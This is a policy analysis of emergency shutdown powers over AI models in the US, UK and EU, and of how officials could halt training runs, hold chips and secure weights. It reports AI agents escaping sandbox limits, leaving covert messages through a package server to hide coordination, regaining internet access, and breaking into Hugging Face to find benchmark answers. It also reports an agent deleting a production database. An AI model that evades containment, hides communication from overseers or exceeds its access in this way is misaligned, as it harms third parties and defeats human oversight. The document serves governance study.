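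The fourth category is very wide. The bill gives examples, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission, but the list is not exhaustive. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's production database in April while trying to fix a login problem. If a covered model had done that, the incident could well count as a loss of control, even though it harmed only one business. A company with hundreds of millions of users might have to report such incidents constantly.

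The trigger is also narrow because the incident must already have happened, so the Secretary could not issue an order based on a forecast. The Secretary could still act before anyone was hurt, since a model that hides its abilities from a monitor has caused a covered incident even if it does no other damage. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill, said it would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only in the part about what companies must be able to do.

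### From the incident report to the courtroom

A company must report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The Secretary may order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not have to wait for the company's report, hold a hearing or give the company written reasons.

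Once it receives the order, the company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic record of how the system ran), notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. CISA must verify compliance by audit, on-site inspection or other forensic review, but only after the company confirms. If the company never confirmed, CISA would have to rely on its separate powers to investigate and issue subpoenas.

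Suppose the bill is law and the Secretary orders a shutdown at noon on Monday 1 March 2027. The company has until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the system stays off in the meantime. If it uses the full 48 hours, the Secretary has until 8 March to decide, and failure to answer by then counts as a refusal. The company has until 30 April to petition the federal appeals court in Washington.

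The bill does not require the company to wait for the Secretary's answer before going to court. The company could petition on 1 March and ask the judges to suspend the order while they considered the case. But the court has no deadline, and the company might win only after its customers had moved to a competitor.

The order has no end date, and the Secretary does not have to state what the company must do to get the order lifted. If the company missed the April deadline and then fixed the fault in May, it could ask for a new decision, but the bill would give it no right to one.

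The Secretary must send Congress a report on the incident, the determination behind the order and the actions ordered, but this report has no deadline either. A Secretary could legally shut down a widely used system in March and report to Congress in December. Nonpublic information that companies submit is also exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so the public might learn of an order mainly from the notices to users.

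### How OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to training runs that began in May. OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers, and many were not supposed to reach the internet or each other. On 12 May an agent left a note for others in Artifactory, a program that supplied the sandboxes with software packages. Other agents found notes there and began using Artifactory as a message board. By 26 May one agent had found a way onto the internet.

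An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the message board but decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity caused an Artifactory outage. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, which erased the message board, and resumed its tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and had regained internet access.

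The test, ExploitGym, measured how well models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and agents stuck on these tasks looked for the answers elsewhere. They guessed that Hugging Face, where developers share models and data, might have the answers. Between 10 and 12 July they broke in, using passwords left exposed online and previously unknown flaws. Axios reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

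Hugging Face contained the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 19 July, an alert about its own network led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. OpenAI connected them to the intrusion the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

A research model that OpenAI had never intended to release was mainly responsible (OpenAI, 2026). Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in use outside the company, had a smaller role. They reproduced one of the break-ins and copied private test data into a public dataset.

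OpenAI afterwards quarantined the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to deploy. It also changed its rules so that staff should pause any activity that causes a very severe alert if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Would the bill have applied?

OpenAI would have had a good argument that the attack was not a covered incident, because it began in an internal evaluation with 898 set tasks and an automatic grader, which is structured testing by any ordinary meaning. O'Grady (2026) complains in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* that the exclusion for structured testing leaves out exactly the events that prompted the bill. Lieu himself points out that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar break-ins during testing, so the exclusion could affect those cases too.

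The government would reply that the test did not extend beyond the sandbox. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, and its servers were not a controlled environment. This reading fits the likely purpose of the exclusion, which is to let companies provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without reporting it every time. But the bill requires a controlled environment only in its definition of red-teaming. It does not define "other structured testing", and it repeats the exclusion in its definition of loss of control.

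It is also unclear whether the bill covers an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others, but the text is a little less clear. A company must offer a system to others to be a covered entity, but a system can be covered technology because of its computing cost alone. The government could argue that OpenAI is a covered entity because of the models it sells, and that the Secretary may therefore act on an incident involving any of its expensive models. OpenAI would answer that the definition refers to "such technology" throughout, and that it had never offered this model to anyone.

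If the bill did apply, its reporting deadline would depend on when OpenAI became aware of the incident. If the 27 June alert counted as awareness, the report was due by 12 July, the day the agents spread across several groups of Hugging Face's servers. If OpenAI became aware only on 20 July, it was due by 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public. The staff who saw the June alert did not think it serious enough to stop a test, so OpenAI would presumably have argued for the later date. A workable statute would need a much shorter deadline and a clearer rule on whose knowledge counts.

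By 20 July the Secretary would have had little left to shut down. An order might still have helped preserve evidence and let CISA check that the research model was offline. Without an order, that check depended on OpenAI and the outside experts it chose to involve.

### Training runs, chips and weights

If a start-up with no customers or revenue raised $5 billion, rented 100,000 chips and trained a model that can break into banks, it would not be a covered entity, and the Secretary could not order it to do anything. CISA might lower the revenue threshold by rule. It is less certain that CISA could drop the customer requirement, because courts might not let an agency remove part of a definition and call it an update.

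The Act would cover an established developer because of its existing products, but the developer's next training run would still be largely outside the Act's reach. The run in the earlier example would use less than $100 million of computing power in its first two weeks. Tests carried out during training would fall under the testing exclusion. Officials who only feared what the finished model could do would have no incident to cite.

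The four actions a company must be able to take all concern a model that is already running. An order "may include" any of them, so government lawyers could argue that the Secretary may also order other actions, such as a pause in training. A judge would probably be sceptical, at least if the training run was producing a new model that had nothing to do with the incident.

The government would have a better argument about reinforcement learning. During this stage, a model has to attempt tasks, which is a form of inference. An order to stop all inference by a particular model would therefore also stop its reinforcement learning, but it would not stop the developer from starting again with a different model.

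The bill requires the company to preserve the weights but leaves them in its possession. Officials could not copy them, guard them or move them somewhere safer, and the bill does not prohibit the company from continuing to study or modify a copy. The bill also gives officials no control over chips, so a company that had shut down one model could use the same machines to train another the same day.

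### What $20 million a day means to a leading lab

A company that violates an emergency order faces a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day. For other violations, such as a late incident report, the maximum is $2 million a day.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026). That is about $185 million a day. The maximum penalty for defying an order is about 11 per cent of the company's daily revenue, and the $2 million penalty is about 1 per cent.

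If a shutdown stopped all of that revenue for 30 days, it would cost Anthropic about $5.5 billion. Defying the order for 30 days would cost at most $600 million in penalties. The loss from complying could be smaller, because an order might cover only one model, some customers would switch to another of the company's models, and the company would save some running costs. But if an order stopped more than about 11 per cent of its revenue, the lost sales would exceed the penalty alone.

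The Secretary could impose the penalty only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and would have to consider any good-faith effort to comply. The bill also doesn't count a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company fixes it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose off switch failed in an emergency would probably try to use this exception to avoid a penalty.

The more serious threat is a lawsuit. The Secretary can refer an actual or imminent violation to the Attorney General, who can ask a district court for an injunction. A company that defied the injunction would be in contempt of court, and the judge could keep raising the fines until it obeyed. The bill creates no criminal offence, so an executive would risk jail only by defying the court.

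### Arguments for and against the bill

Lieu mainly argues that emergencies are "the wrong time to invent procedure". He compares a shutdown order to a recall of contaminated food or defective cars, and says that in June Washington had to improvise with a trade law whose only options were inaction and a worldwide shutdown. This is a good argument for a statute. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another supporter, adds that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. An order is useless if the company cannot carry it out, so the duty to keep an off switch may do more good than the emergency power.

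The sponsors also cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute, in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring companies to keep this capability. As they describe it, the poll covered an off switch but not who should be able to order its use.

The Secretary's order has to be proportionate, and a company could challenge a full shutdown on that ground. But the Secretary does not have to try a milder measure first or explain why it would fail. Lieu describes the response as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do", which is slightly stricter than what the text requires.

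O'Grady mainly objects that a required kill switch is a deliberate weakness that attackers will try to exploit. O'Grady compares it to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip the following year. The analogy is imperfect, as O'Grady admits, because the Clipper Chip put secrets at risk, while a kill switch could take a service offline.

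The analogy is weaker than that, because the bill leaves the switch with the company instead of giving the government its own, and any company that hosts a model can already turn it off. O'Grady is more persuasive about dependence. If banks and power companies run on a few AI systems, a mistaken order or a hacker with access to the switch could disrupt all of them at once. Foreign customers may also hesitate to rely on a system that Washington can order offline.

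The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) dismisses the bill as a response to science fiction. The article opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. This scenario has become less far-fetched. On 19 July OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and could read credentials for its security monitoring tool. They did not lock anyone out, but an off switch that depended on the same machines might have been at risk. The bill does not expressly require companies to keep the switch beyond the model's reach, and CISA should add that requirement to its rules.

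### Status, and the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act

Lieu wants the bill to pass before the current Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills expire and have to be reintroduced. At the end of November, it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. If he had to reintroduce it, he would be in a better position than he was in July, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November and will hold the majority in the new Congress. Broadband Breakfast reports that he is also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Republicans may be harder to win over. At a hearing in early December, they complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

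Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, a U.S. House bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would give the Secretary of Commerce a similar but broader power to halt training and internal use as well as public release. The power has no revenue test and no exclusion for testing. Each order would expire unless the Secretary renewed it on fresh findings, and would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The penalty is up to $10 million a day, half the maximum in Lieu's bill, but anyone who wilfully disobeys an order could also go to prison for up to ten years. Trahan outlined a revised version on 19 November, but its text had not appeared by the end of the month.

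If Congress passed both bills as introduced, they could conflict. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to that section. The AI Kill Switch Act does not refer to it, so a developer that received a shutdown order from Homeland Security could argue that only the Secretary of Commerce could issue one. Homeland Security would have to reply that it was responding to a past incident and not to an imminent risk, which would be hard to argue during an emergency.

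## Shutdown powers in Britain and the European Union

In Britain, supporters of a shutdown power have tried to add one to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill would update the rules on how companies in sectors such as energy, health and water protect their computer systems, and extend those rules to data centres. It has not become law. The House of Commons considered the House of Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords were due to take up the bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

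Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to require a company to withdraw an AI model from the European market.

### Sobel's new clause 12

Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, put forward the British proposal for a Commons debate in June 2026. A campaign group worked with him on it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs supported it, including George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister.

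Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), usually called new clause 12, would have let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems that it used or deployed, in an emergency. The Secretary of State would have had no such powers until ministers made the regulations, which they could have chosen not to do.

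To declare an emergency, the Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise of a computer system the bill protects, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. The power would apply whether the AI had acted alone or a human hacker had used it.

A risk would count as catastrophic if it had a reasonable likelihood of causing large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significantly weakening national security, defence or intelligence, or doing severe, large-scale harm to human life. If an AI agent got into a water company's control system and could cut off a city's water, the minister could probably act before the city lost its supply.

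Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the Secretary of State would have to give Parliament a report explaining the reasons for it and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The order would have no end date, and Parliament would not have to approve it. A data centre could reopen only after completing a "post-mortem" process that included reporting on the incident and taking steps to prevent another one.

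The regulations would also have to require data centre operators to have equipment for carrying out a shutdown, maintain a secure way for the minister to contact them, and hold regular emergency exercises. These requirements may be the most useful part of the clause, because a drill could reveal that night staff don't know which machines to switch off.

Failing to meet these requirements would be an offence. If the minister reasonably believed that someone had committed the offence or might be about to, officials could close the premises, turn off systems, or take any other action necessary to control the risk. The clause does not expressly mention entering a building, so the regulations would need to cover that too.

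Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that operators would get as much notice as possible and could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. But the text requires written notice only after officials have stepped in, when they would have to explain what they had done and why as soon as reasonably practicable. The operator could then go to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, add new ones, or order compensation.

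These rights apply only when officials step in themselves. An operator that obeyed the minister's order at once would have no express right to compensation under the clause. It could ask a court to review whether the order was lawful, but British courts seldom award damages in such cases. The clause would therefore give a company that resisted a better chance of compensation than one that cooperated, which Sobel surely did not intend.

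### Whether the clause reaches a model in training

A model still in training could not create an emergency under new clause 12, because it does not yet have the users the clause requires. The AI system responsible for the emergency must be one that a data centre has "used or deployed", which the clause defines as making it available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to companies that run essential services.

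The clause could stop a training run only as a side effect. If a released model caused an emergency and the minister closed the whole data centre, any training run there would stop too, but the developer could restart it from a checkpoint somewhere else. The duties to install equipment and hold drills do cover data centres used for training, so an operator might have to maintain a switch that the minister could not order it to use on a training run.

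ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said the clause would also help if the government had reason to believe that someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. Sobel said that such a system "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts". But the clause mentions superintelligence only in a list of subjects for a report to Parliament every six months. This could be the first legal definition of superintelligence, as ControlAI points out, but it would not give the minister any power to stop such a project.

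### From the Commons to the Lords

MPs debated the clause on 16 June, four days after the American order against Anthropic. According to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Sobel argued that having data centres in Britain lets the government regulate them. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, cited the loss of foreign access to Fable 5 as a warning about relying on American suppliers.

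The government had not endorsed Sobel's clause, and the Commons did not add it to the bill. In August, Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding proposed a revised version in the Lords, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

The peers' version is broader in that the emergency could come from an AI system "operating from data centres or deployed on a substantial scale". Because of the word "or", an unreleased model could count. If a model escaped during a British developer's internal test and attacked the electricity grid, the minister could close the data centre even though the model had no customers. The minister would still have to wait until the model had compromised something, and could not act on a forecast alone.

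The peers also extended the duties to companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale, and set a maximum sentence of two years in prison for failing to meet them. But they seem to have renumbered the clause without updating its cross-references. Read literally, the clause gives a right to notice and a court hearing when officials use the powers in a subsection that now contains only the criminal penalties. A judge would probably correct the mistake.

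Clement-Jones separately proposed giving the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, the power to set safety standards and inspect developers. If a model failed to meet the standards, the institute could require its developer to suspend or restrict deployment. Officials could act before any attack, once they found that the model's capabilities posed a material risk to the systems behind essential services. The power to suspend would not expressly cover training.

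Kidron's stricter proposal would have required the institute's approval before anyone could offer certain AI products in Britain. Developers would have had to show that their products could not cross "red lines" such as evading human shutdown or copying themselves without permission in ways that threatened data. Proving that a model cannot do something is extremely hard, so this could have kept many ordinary products off the market.

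The Lords do not vote in Grand Committee, so a single objection there stops an amendment. Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that in September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. In late November, Business Quarter described the cyber bill's duties to report cyber incidents but did not mention any power to shut down AI.

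The shutdown proposals also had a practical weakness, because many models that people in Britain use run on computers abroad. Closing a data centre in London would do little to stop a model running in Virginia. The headline of Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) makes a similar point and adds that British companies need to rely less on foreign technology.

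### Secret orders about suppliers

The government proposed a different power in August. It would let a senior minister order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a particular technology supplier, restrict their use of its products or services, or modify, disable or remove equipment they have already installed. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, compares this with the law Britain used to force the Chinese company Huawei's equipment out of its 5G phone networks.

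The new power would cover sectors including data centres, energy, water, transport and health. Ministers could extend it by regulation to anyone they considered engaged in essential activity. The cybersecurity minister, Liz Lloyd, said it would let the government "act before a threat materialises", which neither version of the last-resort clause would allow.

If ministers learned that a foreign government had hidden a back door in an AI model that hospitals use, they could order the hospitals to stop using it and forbid them to discuss the order. The government would have to announce that it had given the order and name the hospitals, but not the developer. It could also withhold details on national security or commercial grounds.

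Ministers would normally have to hear from both the hospitals and the supplier first, but could skip this for national security reasons. They would not have to send the supplier a copy of the order. Each year they would tell Parliament how many directions they had given, which sectors these affected, and how many they had later changed or revoked.

Secrecy makes sense if the supplier is working with foreign spies, but it would stop an honest developer from fixing a mistake it did not know about. Anthropic, for example, needed to know how Amazon's researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards before it could train a classifier to block that method.

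An order of this kind would stop some British customers from using a model, but the developer could keep running it for everyone else. The power to disable equipment could have a greater effect on training. If a British data centre had installed AI chips from a supplier with ties to a hostile state, the minister could order the centre to switch them off, which would stop any training run on them.

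Ministers would take a legal risk if they used this method to stop a dangerous training run on chips from a supplier they trusted. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1968), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a minister must use a power to promote the purposes for which Parliament granted it. A developer could argue that the minister had made up a concern about the chips because no law allowed an order about the model.

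### The October clause on AI incidents

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against AI cyberattacks and loss of control. Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives examples such as identifying and reporting near misses and learning from AI incidents. The government was also planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm.

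A week later the government proposed a new clause. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to help the government understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Detailed regulations would follow after consultation with industry.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that ministers could decide largely for themselves when to inspect an AI company or test its systems. They could also order developers to run their own tests, and could penalise companies that did not comply. Neither Smith nor Telecompaper mentions a power to shut down a model or stop a training run, so the clause seems to deal with investigating incidents and preventing new ones.

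Smith complains that the government introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, leaving one Monday as the only real chance to scrutinise it. The criticism is fair because members of Parliament would have had little time to change the clause, and they normally can only accept or reject the regulations that would later set out the details, not amend them. The promised consultation would help, but it would not give members that power.

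Smith's other objection is to the law's reach over companies abroad. If a British energy company or data centre used a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and come under the law wherever it was based. There is a good reason for this, since a British power station could depend on a model made in California. But it would be hard to inspect an unwilling company abroad, and a developer might respond by releasing its models later in Britain than elsewhere.

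Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. Developers made these decisions before the new clause existed, so the figures show that the concern is realistic but not how much worse the clause would make the problem.

Until Parliament passes a more specific law, a British government facing an AI disaster could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The Act lets ministers make emergency regulations, which can allow property to be taken or destroyed, with or without compensation. Ministers can make them only if there is a threat of serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or if war or terrorism threatens serious damage to security. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days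 in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to make regulations for an emergency that is about to occur, so they could perhaps use it to stop a training run. They would have to show that the need was urgent and that existing laws might not be enough. That would be difficult if the forecast of an emergency were disputed, and the government did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ministers also could not use them to make data centres install shutdown switches or hold drills in advance.

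### How the European Commission can withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce serious risks, protect it from attackers and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

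The Commission would usually start by asking a company for documents. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a danger.

Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may then ask the company to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A restriction might keep the model away from certain customers. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also aims to stop people who already have the model from using it. A recall would work fairly well for a model on the company's own servers, but would do very little if thousands of people had already downloaded the weights.

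Although the Act calls this a request, the Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond.

The Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the company before asking for any of these measures. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Lutnick ended the American controls on Anthropic's models in a similar way.

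The Act sets no deadline for completing an investigation. Once the Commission has finished its evaluation and told a developer that it plans to order a withdrawal, the developer normally has at least ten working days to respond under the product-safety procedure that the Act borrows. In an urgent case the Commission can order the withdrawal first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

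The urgent procedure makes a quick withdrawal legally possible, but the Commission would still have to gather enough evidence to defend its decision in the EU's courts. If the developer sued, the withdrawal would stay in force unless a judge suspended it.

A withdrawal would cover only the European market. The developer could keep selling the model in the United States and keep training its successor, even in a data centre in France. The Act does not let the Commission seize chips or weights, or send officials to switch off a machine.

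### Whether research and internal tests are exempt

By mid-October 2026 the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped from tests and got into other organisations' systems. The Next Web reported that some lawyers argued the Act did not apply to such tests. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

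The lawyers have a strong argument, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before a company puts it on the market or into service. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models still in research or development. The research model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face seems to fit both exemptions, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

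The exemption for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data about a system. The Commission could invoke this exception because Hugging Face's servers were real, but the exception does not fit the facts very well, since OpenAI did not plan to test its agents on Hugging Face.

The Commission has a better argument based on the developer's other duties. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale or use. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, and they can learn this before training ends. These rules would make little sense if everything before release were exempt.

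The Commission could more easily use its powers over GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model was already in use outside OpenAI when agents running it took part in the attack. The Commission could investigate it without deciding whether the exemption covers the unreleased model.

Even if the Commission won the argument about research models, it could not withdraw a model that was never on the market. It would have to evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk before asking for measures to reduce that risk. The Act does not say whether those measures could include pausing a training run.

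## Carrying out an order: halting a run, holding chips and securing weights

Officials have to know that a training run exists before they can stop it, and at present they mostly depend on the developer to tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and found that the United States, Britain and the EU have all relied on companies to report their own computing figures. None of them has an independent technical way to check those figures.

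### Learning about a run

Cloud companies' billing records show how many chips a customer is using, for how long, and how the chips are connected. Ansari thinks governments could use these records now, but the records don't cover a developer that owns its data centre.

Electricity use is harder to interpret. A large data centre might be training a model, answering customers' questions or simulating the climate, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm. Software that also analyses network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Researchers haven't systematically tested it on operators trying to hide what they are doing.

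Inspectors who visit the building would learn less than they do at a nuclear plant, where they can measure uranium enrichment. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a forbidden computation leaves no physical trace to distinguish it from a permitted one. Inspectors would need the company's records and someone to explain them. Officials may be most likely to learn from an employee's tip that a run is dangerous and not just large.

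American authorities have reportedly hidden trackers in certain chip shipments to catch smugglers, according to The Decoder. Trackers help with a suspicious shipment but don't show officials who owns the chips already in the country. Federal agents have long experience of seizing computers, though rarely on this scale. No federal statute gives an agency the job of inspecting data centres for dangerous training runs. Barnett and colleagues judge that governments could inspect and continuously monitor data centres with existing technology. To do so, governments would mainly need legal authority and trained staff.

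### Stopping the computation

Large training runs often break down. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 chips, failed unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, according to *MoFa* (2025). *FFTrainer* (2025) predicts that a cluster of tens of thousands of chips would break down about as often from chip failures alone. Developers therefore save checkpoints regularly and have a practised routine for restarting.

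A checkpoint usually contains more than the weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the other contents, including the run's position in its schedule, the state of the random number generators, and running averages that help determine how much to change each weight next. With all of these, engineers can continue the run almost as if it had never stopped. Someone with only the weights could use the model but would find it harder to resume the run.

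In an orderly stop, engineers save a final checkpoint and then end the job. If officials cut the power instead, the developer loses the work done since the last checkpoint. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) examined 23 abnormal stops during training on 504 chips, with checkpoints about every 2.2 hours, and found an average loss of 0.98 hours. When operators ended a run shortly after a checkpoint, the loss was three to six minutes. The developer can resume after either an orderly stop or a power cut, so it could not plausibly argue that the stop itself had ruined the run.

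The choice between an orderly stop and a power cut matters more for evidence. During an orderly stop, engineers can also copy the contents of the computers' memory, such as the programs an AI agent is running. A power cut destroys that information but leaves the disks unchanged, which is useful if officials suspect that the staff or the AI system would alter the records. Officials should also forbid the company from rebuilding any machine until investigators have copied it. OpenAI erased its agents' message board when it rebuilt Artifactory after the July outage.

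Disconnecting the site from the internet while leaving the machines on is often a good compromise. It can end an attack on outsiders within minutes and still leave time to save a checkpoint. The network inside the building has to keep working during the save, because each chip saves its own part of the model. If the AI system had gained control of the company's administrative tools, officials might have to cut the power. They would have little reason to cut it if they were only worried about what the finished model could do.

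Officials should first tell the company to turn off automatic deletion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a setup that saves a checkpoint every five to ten minutes and keeps only the last three, which would cover no more than half an hour of training. Frontier developers probably keep some older checkpoints for research, and investigators would need those to find out when a dangerous ability first appeared.

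### Checking that the run stays stopped

A complete shutdown is fairly easy to verify because the site's electricity use falls sharply and an inspector can see that the machines are off. Verification is much harder if the company is allowed to use the chips for other work, because someone must then check that none of it is a large training run.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests first excluding computers that could not support such a run, then monitoring the rest. At a single site, engineers might disconnect the fast links between groups of chips. Each group could still answer customers' questions, but the groups could not easily train one large model together. Barnett and colleagues say that limiting these connections in data centres needs no new technology. Ansari questions how long network limits will remain useful, because developers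 are finding ways to train models with less communication between chips.

Officials would have to choose between a full shutdown, which costs the company more, and a partial one, which requires more inspectors. A full shutdown is probably better for the first few days, since officials will not yet know which other uses are safe.

To keep the developer from restarting the run elsewhere, officials could send the large cloud companies a copy of the order on the first day, if the statute let them bind companies other than the developer. Ansari says those companies already routinely suspend customers' accounts.

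### Holding the chips

The main unit of current AI hardware is a rack, a cabinet that holds many chips. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, puts 72 of them in its liquid-cooled GB300 rack. *GB300 NVL72*, by the computer manufacturer RDP, gives the rack's weight as 1.36 tonnes. To remove one, technicians have to disconnect it from power, the network and the cooling pipes, then move it without damaging it. Officials can store the racks in a warehouse if they only want to keep the chips out of use, but to run the chips they need another building with enough power and liquid cooling.

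Sealing the racks in place is faster than removing them and easier to reverse. Officials could lock the power switches, attach seals that show whether anyone has opened a cabinet, and post guards, though posting guards could strengthen the owner's claim for compensation. Idle chips need very little electricity, but the building still needs fire protection and someone to look after the cooling system. The owner's engineers would probably have to stay.

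Removal makes sense if officials can't protect the site or expect the owner to break the seals. Otherwise it mostly adds delay and a risk of damage.

If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company can often stop the run without affecting anyone else in the building. Cutting power to a whole hall is riskier because other customers' computers may rely on the hall's storage, network equipment or cooling. Before cutting power, officials should get a list of those customers and give those such as hospitals time to move their services elsewhere.

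### Controls built into the chips

Officials might not need to visit if they could switch off chips remotely, but that technology is not ready. NVIDIA wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) that its chips do not and should not have kill switches. The company pointed out that hospital scanners and air-traffic systems depend on its chips. An attacker who gained control of a universal off switch could do enormous damage.

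The main alternative is a chip that needs regular permission to keep working. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a fixed allowance of computation. A chip that used up its allowance would stop or slow severely until an authority renewed the allowance, so officials could pause a training run by refusing the renewal. Ansari describes a similar scheme in which an expired licence would cut a chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Intel has sold a product that unlocks processor features in a comparable way.

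Some chips already count their own operations, but engineers designed the counters for finding faults. Ansari considers them too weak to rely on if the owner is uncooperative. According to an estimate Ansari cites, leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure controls, and another four years would pass before enough chips had them. If the companies had begun work in early 2026, officials could not have relied on these controls before late 2031.

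Tracking a chip's location is closer to practical use. A chip can exchange signals with servers at known locations, and the time each reply takes gives a maximum distance to the chip, because no signal travels faster than light. Barnett and colleagues rated hardware-based location tracking as immature in 2025, while Ansari thinks a software version needs engineering but no fundamental research. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Customers have to opt in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*.

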